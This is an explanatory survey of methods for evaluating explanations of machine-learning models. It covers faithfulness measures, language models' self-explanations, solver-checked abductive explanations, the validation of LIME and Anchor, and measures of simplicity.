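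The measurement also depends on how a feature is removed. An evaluator could replace the test result with the most common one instead of a negative one. In a clinic where most patients test positive, this would leave positive results unchanged, so the test would appear not to matter for those patients. Removal can also create inputs unlike any in the training data, and the score may then drop only because the input is unusual.

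Shanklin and colleagues prove that the measures can rank the same attributions in opposite orders. They construct a model with four features that outputs 20 when all four are present, and compare three attributions for that output. For each, the rationale is the two features with the highest attribution scores.

| Explanation | Attributions | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
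|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 12, 3, 2, 1 | features 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| E2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| E3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure favours a different explanation. E1 has zero infidelity because its numbers are exactly how much the score falls when each feature is removed on its own. However, it is the worst explanation by sufficiency, because feature 1 contributes its 12 points only in combination with others, and features 1 and 2 alone score just 1. Sufficiency favours E2 over E3, since features 2 and 3 alone score 7 and features 3 and 4 alone score 6. Removing each pair from the full set favours E3, since the score falls to 1 without features 3 and 4 but only to 5 without features 2 and 3.

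Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the reversals don't depend on features that sometimes help and sometimes hurt. The example is invented, so it can't show how often such conflicts occur, but Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the same explanation faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

### Justifying a measure

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these measures test different claims, rather than that some of them are faulty. A list of features could mean that the answer depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on that claim and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues propose that evaluators justify these decisions by the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

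Shanklin and colleagues' test case is the letter that US lenders must send to people they turn down, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors. The method switches the factors from one applicant's values to the other's and averages each factor's effect on the score over every possible order of switching. In the researchers' illustration, the reference applicant was at a favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues think the setting supports a reference closer to the approval threshold, because the lender has to explain why it refused the applicant instead of approving them, and an official example compares applicants with those at or just above the passing score.

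It is harder to decide how an explanation should treat combined effects. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a letter with room for two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem, but it would fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one would then change nothing, so neither would appear in the letter.

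Shanklin and colleagues leave that choice open, so their approach narrows the options but doesn't always leave only one. It does require evaluators to justify their choice of measure. They should probably also choose it before they see any scores, because someone who can pick from several measures afterwards has a good chance of finding one that favours their explanation.

### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

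All these measures change a model's inputs and record its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the steps of the computation to match. They define an explanation of a neural network as explanatorily faithful, over a given dataset, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations.

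Suppose the triage model gives two points for a positive test and one each for a fever and a cough, and refers anyone with at least two points. The rule "refer if T, or if F and C" agrees with it in all eight rows, so its fidelity is 100%, but the model has no step that checks for a fever and a cough together. This matters to someone who wants to stop the model from wrongly referring patients with a fever and a cough but a negative test. Someone relying on the rule would try to delete the part about fever and cough, which the model doesn't have. Raising the threshold to three points would stop the wrong referrals, but the model would also stop referring patients with a positive test and no symptoms. Giving half a point for a cough would work, but only someone who knew about the points would think of it.

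Explanatory faithfulness is harder to measure. The requirement to "closely match" leaves the evaluator to decide how closely and on what data, much as the behavioural measures do. An explanation that reproduced every activation would also be as unreadable as the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the approach relies on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. A doctor who only wants to predict the model's referrals doesn't need explanatory faithfulness, because a rule that gives the same outputs is enough.

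### Language models' explanations of themselves

A language model can write an explanation of its own answer, but a fluent explanation may have little to do with how the model reached that answer. Mayne and colleagues test such explanations by whether they help an observer predict what the model will do next:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question about a described case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
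2. The researchers take a second case from the same dataset that differs from the first in at most two features.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first case and answer but not the explanation, and predicts the first model's answer to the second case.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again with the explanation.
5. The first model answers the second case, and the researchers score both predictions.

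The normalised gain is (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀), where A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and A₁ is their accuracy with them. It is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations produce. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from 2025 with five predictors, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets about health, business and ethics. Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model, with normalised gains between 11% and 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%, a normalised gain of 35%.

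Although the explanations improved predictions on average, about 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The average gain was 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on these moral dilemmas, where explanations from some smaller models made predictions worse.

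To test whether the models' explanations drew on self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a higher normalised gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making, but the advantage is small. In the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. In every family the substitutes delivered around nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could have supplied.

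Some of the gain in accuracy came from reducing the predictors' tendency, without explanations, to predict a changed answer far too often. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. The test also used cases in which the models being explained had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. Because the gain is an average, Mayne and colleagues warn that it may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

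## Proving that an explanation is sufficient for a prediction

An average over sampled cases can hide a case in which an explanation fails. An evaluator can instead use logic to check whether the feature values in an explanation guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The evaluator writes the model as a formula, fixes the values in the explanation and leaves the other features open. A solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of logical statements true, then searches for values of the open features that change the prediction. If none exist, the fixed values are sufficient.

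Take a patient with a cough, no fever and a negative test, whom the triage model does not refer, and the explanation "no positive test and no fever". Write R for "refer", ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ↔ for "exactly when". The solver receives four statements:

1. R ↔ (T ∨ (F ∧ C)), which is the model
2. ¬T
3. ¬F
4. R, the opposite of the model's prediction

Statements 2 and 3 make the right-hand side of statement 1 false whether or not the patient has a cough, so R must be false, which contradicts statement 4. No patient can satisfy all four statements, which proves that the explanation is sufficient.

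In the notation from the train example, the fixed values X and the model M together entail the prediction π, written X ∪ {M} ⊨ π. A full description of a train could "explain" any label because nothing restricted the rule linking the description to the label. Here the model is that rule, so only the model's label can follow.

With three yes-or-no features, all eight combinations can be checked by hand. Thirty features have over a billion combinations, but a solver does not have to list them, because each contradiction it finds rules out many at once. Larger models need longer formulas. A boosted-tree model adds up scores from many small decision trees, and each path through a tree becomes an if-then statement. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) uses a toy model that scores seven classes of animal and predicts the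 one with the highest score. One of its trees adds −0.0547 to the score for "amphibian" if the animal has a tail and 0.0079 if it doesn't.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, defines two kinds of explanation that a solver can check. Let v be the input and f(v) the model's prediction. A set of features X is sufficient if:

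for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = f(v)

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is dropped. It answers the question "Why this prediction?" A contrastive explanation answers "Why not another one?" It is a set of features Y that can change the prediction while all the others keep their values, and again no member can be dropped:

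for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v)

Here are both kinds for four of the triage patients:

| Patient | Model | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough only | do not refer | {no T, no F} | {T}, {F} |
| None of the three | do not refer | {no T, no F}, {no T, no C} | {T}, {F, C} |
| Fever and cough | refer | {F, C} | {F}, {C} |
| All three | refer | {T}, {F, C} | {T, F}, {T, C} |

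Each of the last two columns determines the other. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa, because fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction only if it blocks every way of changing that prediction. For the patient with all three features, changing T and F would cancel the referral, and so would changing T and C. Fixing T blocks both changes, and so does fixing F and C.

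An abductive explanation is not always the smallest one available. {F, C} has two features and {T} has one, but removing any feature from either set would make it insufficient.

### Deleting one value at a time

The usual way to find an abductive explanation is to start with the whole input and delete what the prediction doesn't need:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature and ask the solver whether any completion now changes the prediction.
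3. If none does, leave that feature free for good. If one does, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature, then return the values that are still fixed.

For the patient with only a cough, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Feature freed | Values still fixed | Completion that changes the prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | no F, C | positive test, no fever, cough: refer | keep "no T" |
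| F | no T, C | negative test, fever, cough: refer | keep "no F" |
| C | no T, no F | none | drop "C" |

The result is "no positive test and no fever". Neither value can be removed, and the solver returns a counterexample for each. Without "no positive test", the explanation would also cover someone with a positive test, whom the model refers. Without "no fever", it would cover the patient with a fever, a cough and a negative test, whom the model also refers. Every sufficient set must rule out both of these changes, so this is the only abductive explanation for this patient.

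One pass over the features is enough because freeing more features only adds completions, so a value that the algorithm had to keep early on is still necessary at the end. The order in which the algorithm tries to free features affects which explanation it finds. For the patient with all three features, freeing T first leads to {F, C}, while freeing F first and then C leads to {T}.

### The 2019 validation of LIME and Anchor

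A solver can also check an explanation from another method. Ignatiev and colleagues did this for LIME, which fits a simple model to outputs on nearby inputs, and for Anchor, which searches for a short rule that preserves the prediction on sampled cases. They trained boosted trees on five datasets, with 50 trees of depth 3 per class, and explained the prediction for every distinct case. LIME takes the explanation length as an input, so they set it to the length of an abductive explanation of the same case.

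They call an explanation optimistic if it is not sufficient, meaning that another input has the same values but gets a different prediction. In their toy model, Anchor explained why a pit viper was classified as a reptile by its lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad lacks all four too, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. An explanation is pessimistic if it is sufficient but includes values it doesn't need, and realistic if it is sufficient and minimal.

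| Dataset | LIME optimistic | Anchor optimistic | LIME realistic | Anchor realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Lending (bad loans) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 75.6% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism (released prisoners) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| German (credit risk) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Anchor probably did well on the lending data because the task was easy. Abductive explanations for that data averaged 1.4 features, so there was little to leave out. On the German data, abductive explanations averaged 9.0 features, while Anchor's explanations averaged 2.2.

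An explanation counts as optimistic if it has even one counterexample anywhere in the input space. So 99.4% is the share of explanations with at least one counterexample, and those counterexamples may be rare. Some may describe people who could not exist, because the solver treats every combination of values as a possible input.

Later work has mostly confirmed the result. Marques-Silva, a co-author of the 2019 study, reports similar findings for LIME and for SHAP, a program based on Shapley values, though the results were less negative on average when researchers took constraints between features into account. Marques-Silva also cites a study that estimated a significant chance of such explanations being consistent with a different prediction. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, illustrate the practical harm with a loan example. If the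 same explanation fits both an approved application and a declined one, it does not show why the bank declined the second.

Defenders of these tools can object that the tools never came with a guarantee over the whole input space, and the formal definitions support this objection. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on anchors, requires only high precision under a chosen distribution of inputs, and estimates that precision by sampling. The exact guarantee in *MAnchors* (2025) is that the rule's precision reaches a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ.

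The triage model shows how much weaker this is than a proof. Suppose half the hospital's patients test negative, and the usual 2% of all patients have a fever, a cough and a negative test. Then "no positive test", as an explanation for not referring someone, has a precision of 96%. Anchor could report it, because its default target is 95%, but a solver would reject it. If the flu outbreak raised the 2% to 30% and half the patients still tested negative, the explanation's precision would fall to 40%.

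The 2019 study held Anchor to a standard that its definition doesn't include, but the standard wasn't arbitrary. Marques-Silva quotes Anchor's inventors as saying that changes to the other feature values "do not matter", which a reader would naturally take as a guarantee. Anchor has also done badly by its own measure. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) ran it on decision trees with the default target, sampling inputs from the data and then uniformly. Anchor did not manage to be both precise and short in either setting, and its explanations often included features that the tree had not used for the case in question.

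### What a proof costs

LIME and Anchor only need to run the model, but a solver needs the model's complete internals written as a formula. A hospital that uses a model on a vendor's server may not be able to supply those internals.

The other drawback is computing time, which depends on the type of model. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews results that go back to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For NP-hard problems, every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. Computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems are even harder. Finding the smallest abductive explanation of a neural network's prediction is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, because it requires searching through candidate sets of features and, for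 each set, searching through all the completions.

| Model | Any abductive explanation | Smallest abductive explanation | Smallest contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Boosted trees | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard |
| Neural network | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard |

It is easy to check whether a set of fixed feature values guarantees a decision tree's verdict, because one can see whether any path to a different verdict is compatible with those values. The check is useful even though the tree is readable. In one of Marques-Silva's examples, the path to a verdict tests five features, but the values of two of them are enough to guarantee it.

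Worst cases don't always occur in practice. Ignatiev and colleagues needed less than 0.2 seconds on average to validate an explanation on four of their datasets, and 1.3 seconds on the German data. On the German data, repairing a faulty explanation took about 8 seconds, and finding the smallest explanation took about 63 seconds.

### How far neural networks have come

For neural networks, researchers usually make the problem manageable by weakening the guarantee. The open features may vary only within a small distance ε of their original values. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the proof covers images in which the open pixels are slightly lighter or darker, but not an image in which somebody has painted over them.

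Even this is slow if the solver tests one pixel at a time, and pixels that can each be freed separately may change the prediction when freed together. In the triage model, for example, the patient with all three features keeps the referral if only T or only F changes, but not if both do. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates an upper bound on the combined effect of a batch of pixels. If that bound is too small to change the prediction, the whole batch can be freed at once.

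On a network that recognises traffic signs, this method produced explanations averaging 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for VeriX+, the leading earlier method. The new method was faster on all four networks compared, but on one of them its explanations were larger, at 333 pixels against 313. Its bounds are cautious, so some pixels stay in an explanation only because the method could not prove them irrelevant. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore claim that their explanations are minimal only relative to their verifier, the program that does the proving. They also produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, on small colour photographs.

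De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, worked with a network of about 230,000 activations, the units whose non-linear behaviour makes verification hard. With each verifier query limited to 60 seconds, standard explanations took about seven hours per colour photograph. They contained 731 features on average, all included because the verifier had run out of time.

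They fix this by reporting three groups of features: those the verifier has proved irrelevant, those for which it has found a change that alters the prediction, and those it could not decide. They also let the undecided features vary in later questions, which makes counterexamples easier to find. This cut the time to under two hours. The new explanations averaged 733 features, of which 467 came with a counterexample and 266 remained undecided. These averages cover only three images, but reporting the three groups is an improvement regardless, because a reader can now tell a proven result from a timeout.

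According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), verifiers now routinely handle moderately large image networks but still have significant difficulty with transformers. Proofs that an explanation is sufficient are therefore unlikely to be available soon for the large language models whose self-explanations Mayne and colleagues tested.

### Guaranteeing confidence and asking other questions

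An abductive explanation guarantees the predicted class but not the model's confidence in it. In the points version of the triage model, a positive test adds two points, and a fever and a cough add one each, so a patient with all three has four points. The explanation "positive test" guarantees only two points, the minimum for a referral, so it also covers patients who barely qualify.

Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, measure this gap for boosted trees with two classes. They compute the score closest to the decision boundary among all inputs that fit an explanation and convert it to a confidence between 0 and 1. To get a stronger guarantee, they change one step of the deletion algorithm so that it frees a feature only if this score stays beyond a chosen threshold. In the points model, a threshold of three would give "positive test and fever" or "positive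 test and cough".

On a spam dataset with 57 features, the model's average confidence in its positive predictions was 0.92, but the ordinary explanations guaranteed a confidence of only 0.52. Requiring the worst score to be at least 75% of the original raised the guarantee to 0.89 and the average length from 13 features to 19. In 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and class, another explanation of the same length gave a stronger guarantee. These guarantees concern the model's own confidence, which can be high even when the prediction is wrong.

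Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, present a query language designed to let users ask their own questions without needing a new algorithm for each one. It applies to models with yes-or-no features and outputs. A user could ask whether a feature belongs to every abductive explanation of a prediction, to some or to none. For the triage patient with only a cough, T and F belong to every abductive explanation and C belongs to none.

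An earlier language, FOIL, could not express a query for a smallest abductive explanation, even for decision trees. Explainer can, because it can compare explanations by the number of features they fix. Checking a property of an explanation with a fixed query takes a fixed number of calls to a solver, however large the model is. Computing an explanation takes a number of calls that grows polynomially with model size. Both results assume that it is quick to check whether all completions of a partly specified input get the same output. This is true of decision trees and some kinds of logical circuit, but not of neural networks in general.

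### Limits of a proof

A proof of sufficiency describes only the model's behavior. The solver's premises include no medical facts, so it can prove "fever and cough" sufficient for a referral just as easily as "positive test".

A proof also doesn't have to show how the model computes its answer. The definitions of abductive and contrastive explanations depend only on outputs, so two models that agree on every input have the same explanations. Shapiro's opaque chess tree and readable chess rule would have the same explanations, as do the versions of the triage model with and without points.

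An explanation can be provably sufficient for a prediction and still omit the only feature that the model uses to score the predicted class. In the toy model, the score for "reptile" depends only on whether the animal is venomous. Yet the abductive explanation that Ignatiev and colleagues give for the pit viper is that it has no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Those six values keep the scores of the other six classes at −0.0537 or below, and "reptile" gets −0.0445 even without venom, so the model predicts "reptile" either way. The explanation is also minimal, since removing any of the six values would make it insufficient.

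## Judging whether an explanation is simple enough

The pit viper explanation has six feature values, and dropping any of them would break the guarantee. Whether six is few enough depends on why one wants a simple explanation. A simple rule might predict new cases better, be more probable than its rivals before anyone has looked at the data, or just be easier to read. People often treat these reasons as one under the name Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume more than necessary. But evidence for one reason isn't evidence for the others. For example, even if people apply short rules faster than long ones, short rules may not predict better.

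### Shorter rules and new cases

In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected to this mixing of reasons. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, he argued that when two models make the same number of errors on the training data, neither theory nor experiment justifies expecting the simpler one to make fewer errors on new cases. He accepted Occam's razor only as a preference for models that people can understand.

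Murphy and Pazzani's decision trees illustrate the objection. No tree with fewer than eight questions can express their concept, so any smaller tree that fitted the 20 training cases misclassified at least one of the other 12. A learner that returned the smallest fitting tree would therefore have been wrong whenever one of these smaller trees fitted the training cases.

Yet learners that stick to simple rules often predict better, because they are less able to memorise the data. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, reconciles the two observations. Learning theory gives a reason to prefer a simple set of candidate rules, chosen before seeing the data, but not a simple rule within that set. The usual measure of a set's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which its rules can give every possible combination of answers. The three rules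 "refer if T", "refer if F" and "refer if C" have a VC dimension of 1, because two patients allow four combinations of answers and three rules can't produce them all. The set of all 256 possible triage rules has a VC dimension of 8, because its rules can give every combination of answers for the eight rows.

If the VC dimension is finite, then with high probability every rule in the set satisfies

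error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + ε

where ε shrinks as the training sample grows and is larger for sets with a higher VC dimension. Because ε is the same for the whole set, two rules with equal training error get the same bound, however long they are. The guarantee is also relative to the set. A learner restricted to the three one-feature rules can be confident of finding nearly the best of them, but none of them matches the triage model. Sterkenburg therefore holds that prior knowledge limits how far the push towards simplicity should go. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* also denies that Occam algorithms, learners whose guarantees come from compressing the data, provide an epistemic justification for the razor.

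### Counting literals and bits

Counting rules or literals is the easiest way to measure an explanation's simplicity, but a short explanation can be hard to use. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which a driver should take every left turn that doesn't lead onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. Those directions might be the most compact description of a route, but drivers wouldn't want to use them.

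Description length is a more refined measure because it also accounts for a rule's errors. *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles* (2025) gives it as L(h) + L(E|h), the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data given the hypothesis. In practice, the second term is the length of a list of exceptions.

Take the triage model's eight decisions as the data. There are six possible literals (T, F, C and their negations), so each one costs log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Picking out one of the eight rows as an exception costs log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Ignoring the separators between rules, the costs are as follows:

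| Description of the model | Literals | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer if T, with one exception | 2.6 bits | 3 bits | 5.6 bits |
| Refer if T, or if F and C | 7.8 bits | 0 | 7.8 bits |
| A plain list of the eight decisions | – | – | 8 bits |
| Refer everyone, with three exceptions | 0 | 9 bits | 9 bits |

The shortest description is a rule with an exception for the patient with a fever, a cough and a negative test. That patient's referral most needs explaining, but the exception gives no reason for it. A rule that fits every case without an exception is only slightly shorter than a plain list.

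These totals depend on the vocabulary. If the hospital had a single symbol for "fever and cough", there would be eight literals at 3 bits each. The exact rule would then use only two literals and take 6 bits, the same as "refer if T" with its exception.

The rule selected can also depend on the amount of data. Popper, an ILP system that *HyDI* (2026) builds on, minimises the sum of literals and misclassified examples. If conclusions count as literals, "refer if T" has two and the exact rule has five. If two patients in a sample of 100 have a fever, a cough and a negative test, "refer if T" has a total of 4 and is selected. If there are four such patients in a sample of 200, its total is 6 and the exact rule is selected, although the model hasn't changed. *HyDI* also tries counting one kind of error three times. On the eight rows, counting each missed referral three times would give "refer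 everyone" the lowest total, at 4. *Efficient rule induction by ignoring pointless rules* (2025) avoids these trade-offs by minimising errors first and literals second, which selects the exact rule in all these cases.

Description length also corresponds to prior probability. An efficient code gives a hypothesis h a length of −log₂ P(h), where P(h) is its probability before the data, so each extra bit halves that probability. With six equally likely literals, each additional literal divides a rule's prior probability by six. This penalty follows from the choice of code, not from evidence about hospitals.

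Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025) state their prior explicitly in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*. In their worked example, the background knowledge contains 16 facts about small numbers, of which four state that a number is prime and six that a number is even. Encoding the condition "prime" takes −log₂(4/16) = 2 bits and "even" takes about 1.4, though each is a single literal. The prior thus favours conditions that apply widely, as well as short rules. Sharma and colleagues report better predictions than with the literals-plus-errors score, especially from few or unbalanced examples. This is good evidence that their prior suits the tasks they tried, but not that people find the rules easier to read. Hocquette and Cropper's comparison of seven such scores in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* doesn't show this either, because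 it judges the scores by how well the resulting rules generalise.

### Redundant conditions in decision trees

A third measure of simplicity is whether an explanation contains anything unnecessary. Decision trees often fail this test. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, use the term "prime implicant" for a set of conditions that, like an abductive explanation, guarantees the prediction but would not if any condition were removed. The conditions on every path through a tree guarantee its prediction, but some may be unnecessary, so a path need not be a prime implicant.

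Suppose a tree for the triage model splits on the test result first. The patient with a fever, a cough and a negative test reaches a referral by the path "negative test, fever, cough", although the fever and cough are enough. If the tree splits on fever first, a patient with only a positive test follows the path "no fever, positive test", although the positive test is enough.

Every tree for this model has at least one path with an unnecessary condition, whatever the order of the questions. The prime implicants for a referral are {T} and {F, C}, and a tree without redundancy would need a path for each. But a patient with all three features would satisfy the conditions of both paths, and each patient can follow only one.

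Removing the redundant conditions also removes differences that depend only on which tree the algorithm happened to learn. The 72 correct trees that Murphy and Pazzani found can lead to the same verdict through different questions, but they compute the same function, so they have the same prime implicants. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show that a program can check in polynomial time whether two trees are equivalent in this way. Listing all the prime implicants is harder, because their number can grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

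A condition may be useful to a reader even if the guarantee holds without it. Dropping "no T" from the first path shortens the reason for the referral, but it hides the negative test that would show a doctor the referral was a mistake.

### Trading certainty for brevity

Even without redundancy, a guaranteed explanation can be too long to understand. Probabilistic explanations give up the guarantee in order to be shorter. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, judge them by precision, which they call local relevance. For an input x and a set of features K, local relevance is the chance that another input with the same values for K gets the same output as x. An abductive explanation has a relevance of 1. The user sets a maximum number of features, and the program looks for the set within that limit that has the highest relevance.

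Their paper is about global explanations, which describe the model as a whole. Global relevance is the average of local relevance over random inputs x. For the triage model, with all eight rows equally likely, it works out as follows:

| Features in K | Global relevance |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| T | 81% |
| T and F | 88% |
| T, F and C | 100% |

The 81% is the average of 100% for patients with a positive test and 62.5% for those with a negative one. For the patient with a fever, a cough and a negative test, the local relevance of T is only 25%, because the model sends home the other three kinds of patient who test negative. A model with two possible outputs gives two random inputs the same output at least half the time, so a relevance of 50% means the features explain nothing.

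Koriche and Bounia trained small neural networks on nine datasets, reduced each feature to a yes-or-no test, and looked for the best explanations of up to five features. These are their best sets of three for five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Tests in the explanation | Global relevance | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | older than 31, more than two prior offences, younger than 25 | 86.2% | 62% |
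| Breast cancer | clump thickness, uniformity of cell shape, chromatin | 86.1% | 98% |
| Mushrooms | no odour, broad gills, smooth stalk above the ring | 76.5% | 100% |
| German credit | no checking account, loan over 18 months, low savings | 75.3% | 70% |
| Tic-tac-toe | top-left, centre and bottom-left squares | 67.4% | 94% |

The length of the explanation a model needs is a poor guide to its accuracy. Three tests nearly determine the output of the COMPAS network, which is wrong about more than a third of people, but three tests explain the mushroom network less well, even though it makes almost no mistakes.

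A greedy program, which adds the most helpful feature at each step, can miss features that matter only in combination. The new method estimates the joint effects of groups of features by running the model on chosen inputs. It found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the greedy program. When the greedy program missed the best set, it never lost more than 1.8 percentage points of relevance. It also finished in under a second, while the new method took between 4 and 41 minutes to find five features on the datasets in the table. The extra time seems worthwhile mainly when one suspects strong interactions, because the greedy program usually failed on artificial problems built around them and the new method did not.

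The method also assumes that features are independent. In the COMPAS explanation, two of the three tests are "older than 31" and "younger than 25", so the 86.2% is partly an average over impossible cases in which both are true.

### Longer rules that people found more plausible

None of this measures what readers think. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a rule more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. "Always predict the most common class" is comprehensible, but few people would accept it as an explanation. In an earlier study of what makes a city good to live in, people rated "many events take place" highly but gave low ratings to a rule about the number of records made and companies based there, although it was just as easy to apply.

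To test whether shorter rules are more plausible, Fürnkranz and colleagues took 158 pairs of learned rules, each with a short rule and a long rule that covered the same or a similar number of examples. They paid online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada seven cents a judgment to rate, on a five-point scale, which rule in a pair was more plausible. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its smell, while the long one used its gills, stalk, ring and spores. The researchers chose topics that would require workers to rely on common sense. They collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people in five experiments, and 1,002 of those judgments tested rule length directly.

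The table gives the correlation (Kendall's τ) between a rule's length and its plausibility. The correlation is positive if people preferred longer rules and zero if length made no difference. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which workers first had to show that they understood "and" to mean that both conditions hold.

| Domain | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation | Correlation after the check on "and" |
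|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | **0.20** | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | **0.37** | **0.28** |

Only the correlations in bold differ significantly from zero. People did not significantly prefer shorter rules in any domain, and they preferred longer ones in two. For cities, the preference disappeared among workers who had passed the check, so some of the earlier workers may have read "and" as "or". But the check also changed who took part. The share of workers who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the second group may have been more careful in general. The mushroom result held after the check, but it is based on only ten pairs of rules, and a few unusual pairs could account for much of it.

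Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for longer rules to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. After reading about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The parallel is imperfect because adding a condition to a rule, unlike adding a detail about Linda, cannot make the rule less likely to be true. If every mushroom that smells of anise is edible, then so is every one that smells of anise and has a ring. Someone who trusts the longer of two such rules more is therefore not making a logical mistake.

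In another experiment, workers saw how often each film rule had been right and how many films it covered. They tended to prefer the rule with the higher success rate, but the number of films made no significant difference to their choice, even though a rate based on 55 films is much less reliable than one based on 995. How plausible people find a rule is therefore a poor substitute for testing its accuracy.

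Fürnkranz and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results on whether simpler explanations are better. In one, larger models made people slower, less accurate and less confident. In another, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that weighed every attribute. The first study measured how well people used a model and the second measured what they were willing to accept, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

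### Leaving out irrelevant detail

An experiment in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) measured use directly, testing two ways of simplifying an explanation that a logic program produces. Removal deletes a condition that all the cases under consideration share, such as spiky leaves when every flower has them. Clustering merges conditions that have the same effect, so that "grows in water" and "grows in mud" become "grows in water or mud".

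Participants learned to classify invented kinds of flower, mushroom and cactus. For each, they saw two positive examples with explanations, then classified six new specimens without explanations. One group got full explanations, and the other three got explanations with clustering, with removal or with both. The reported group sizes were 19, 19, 15 and 44.

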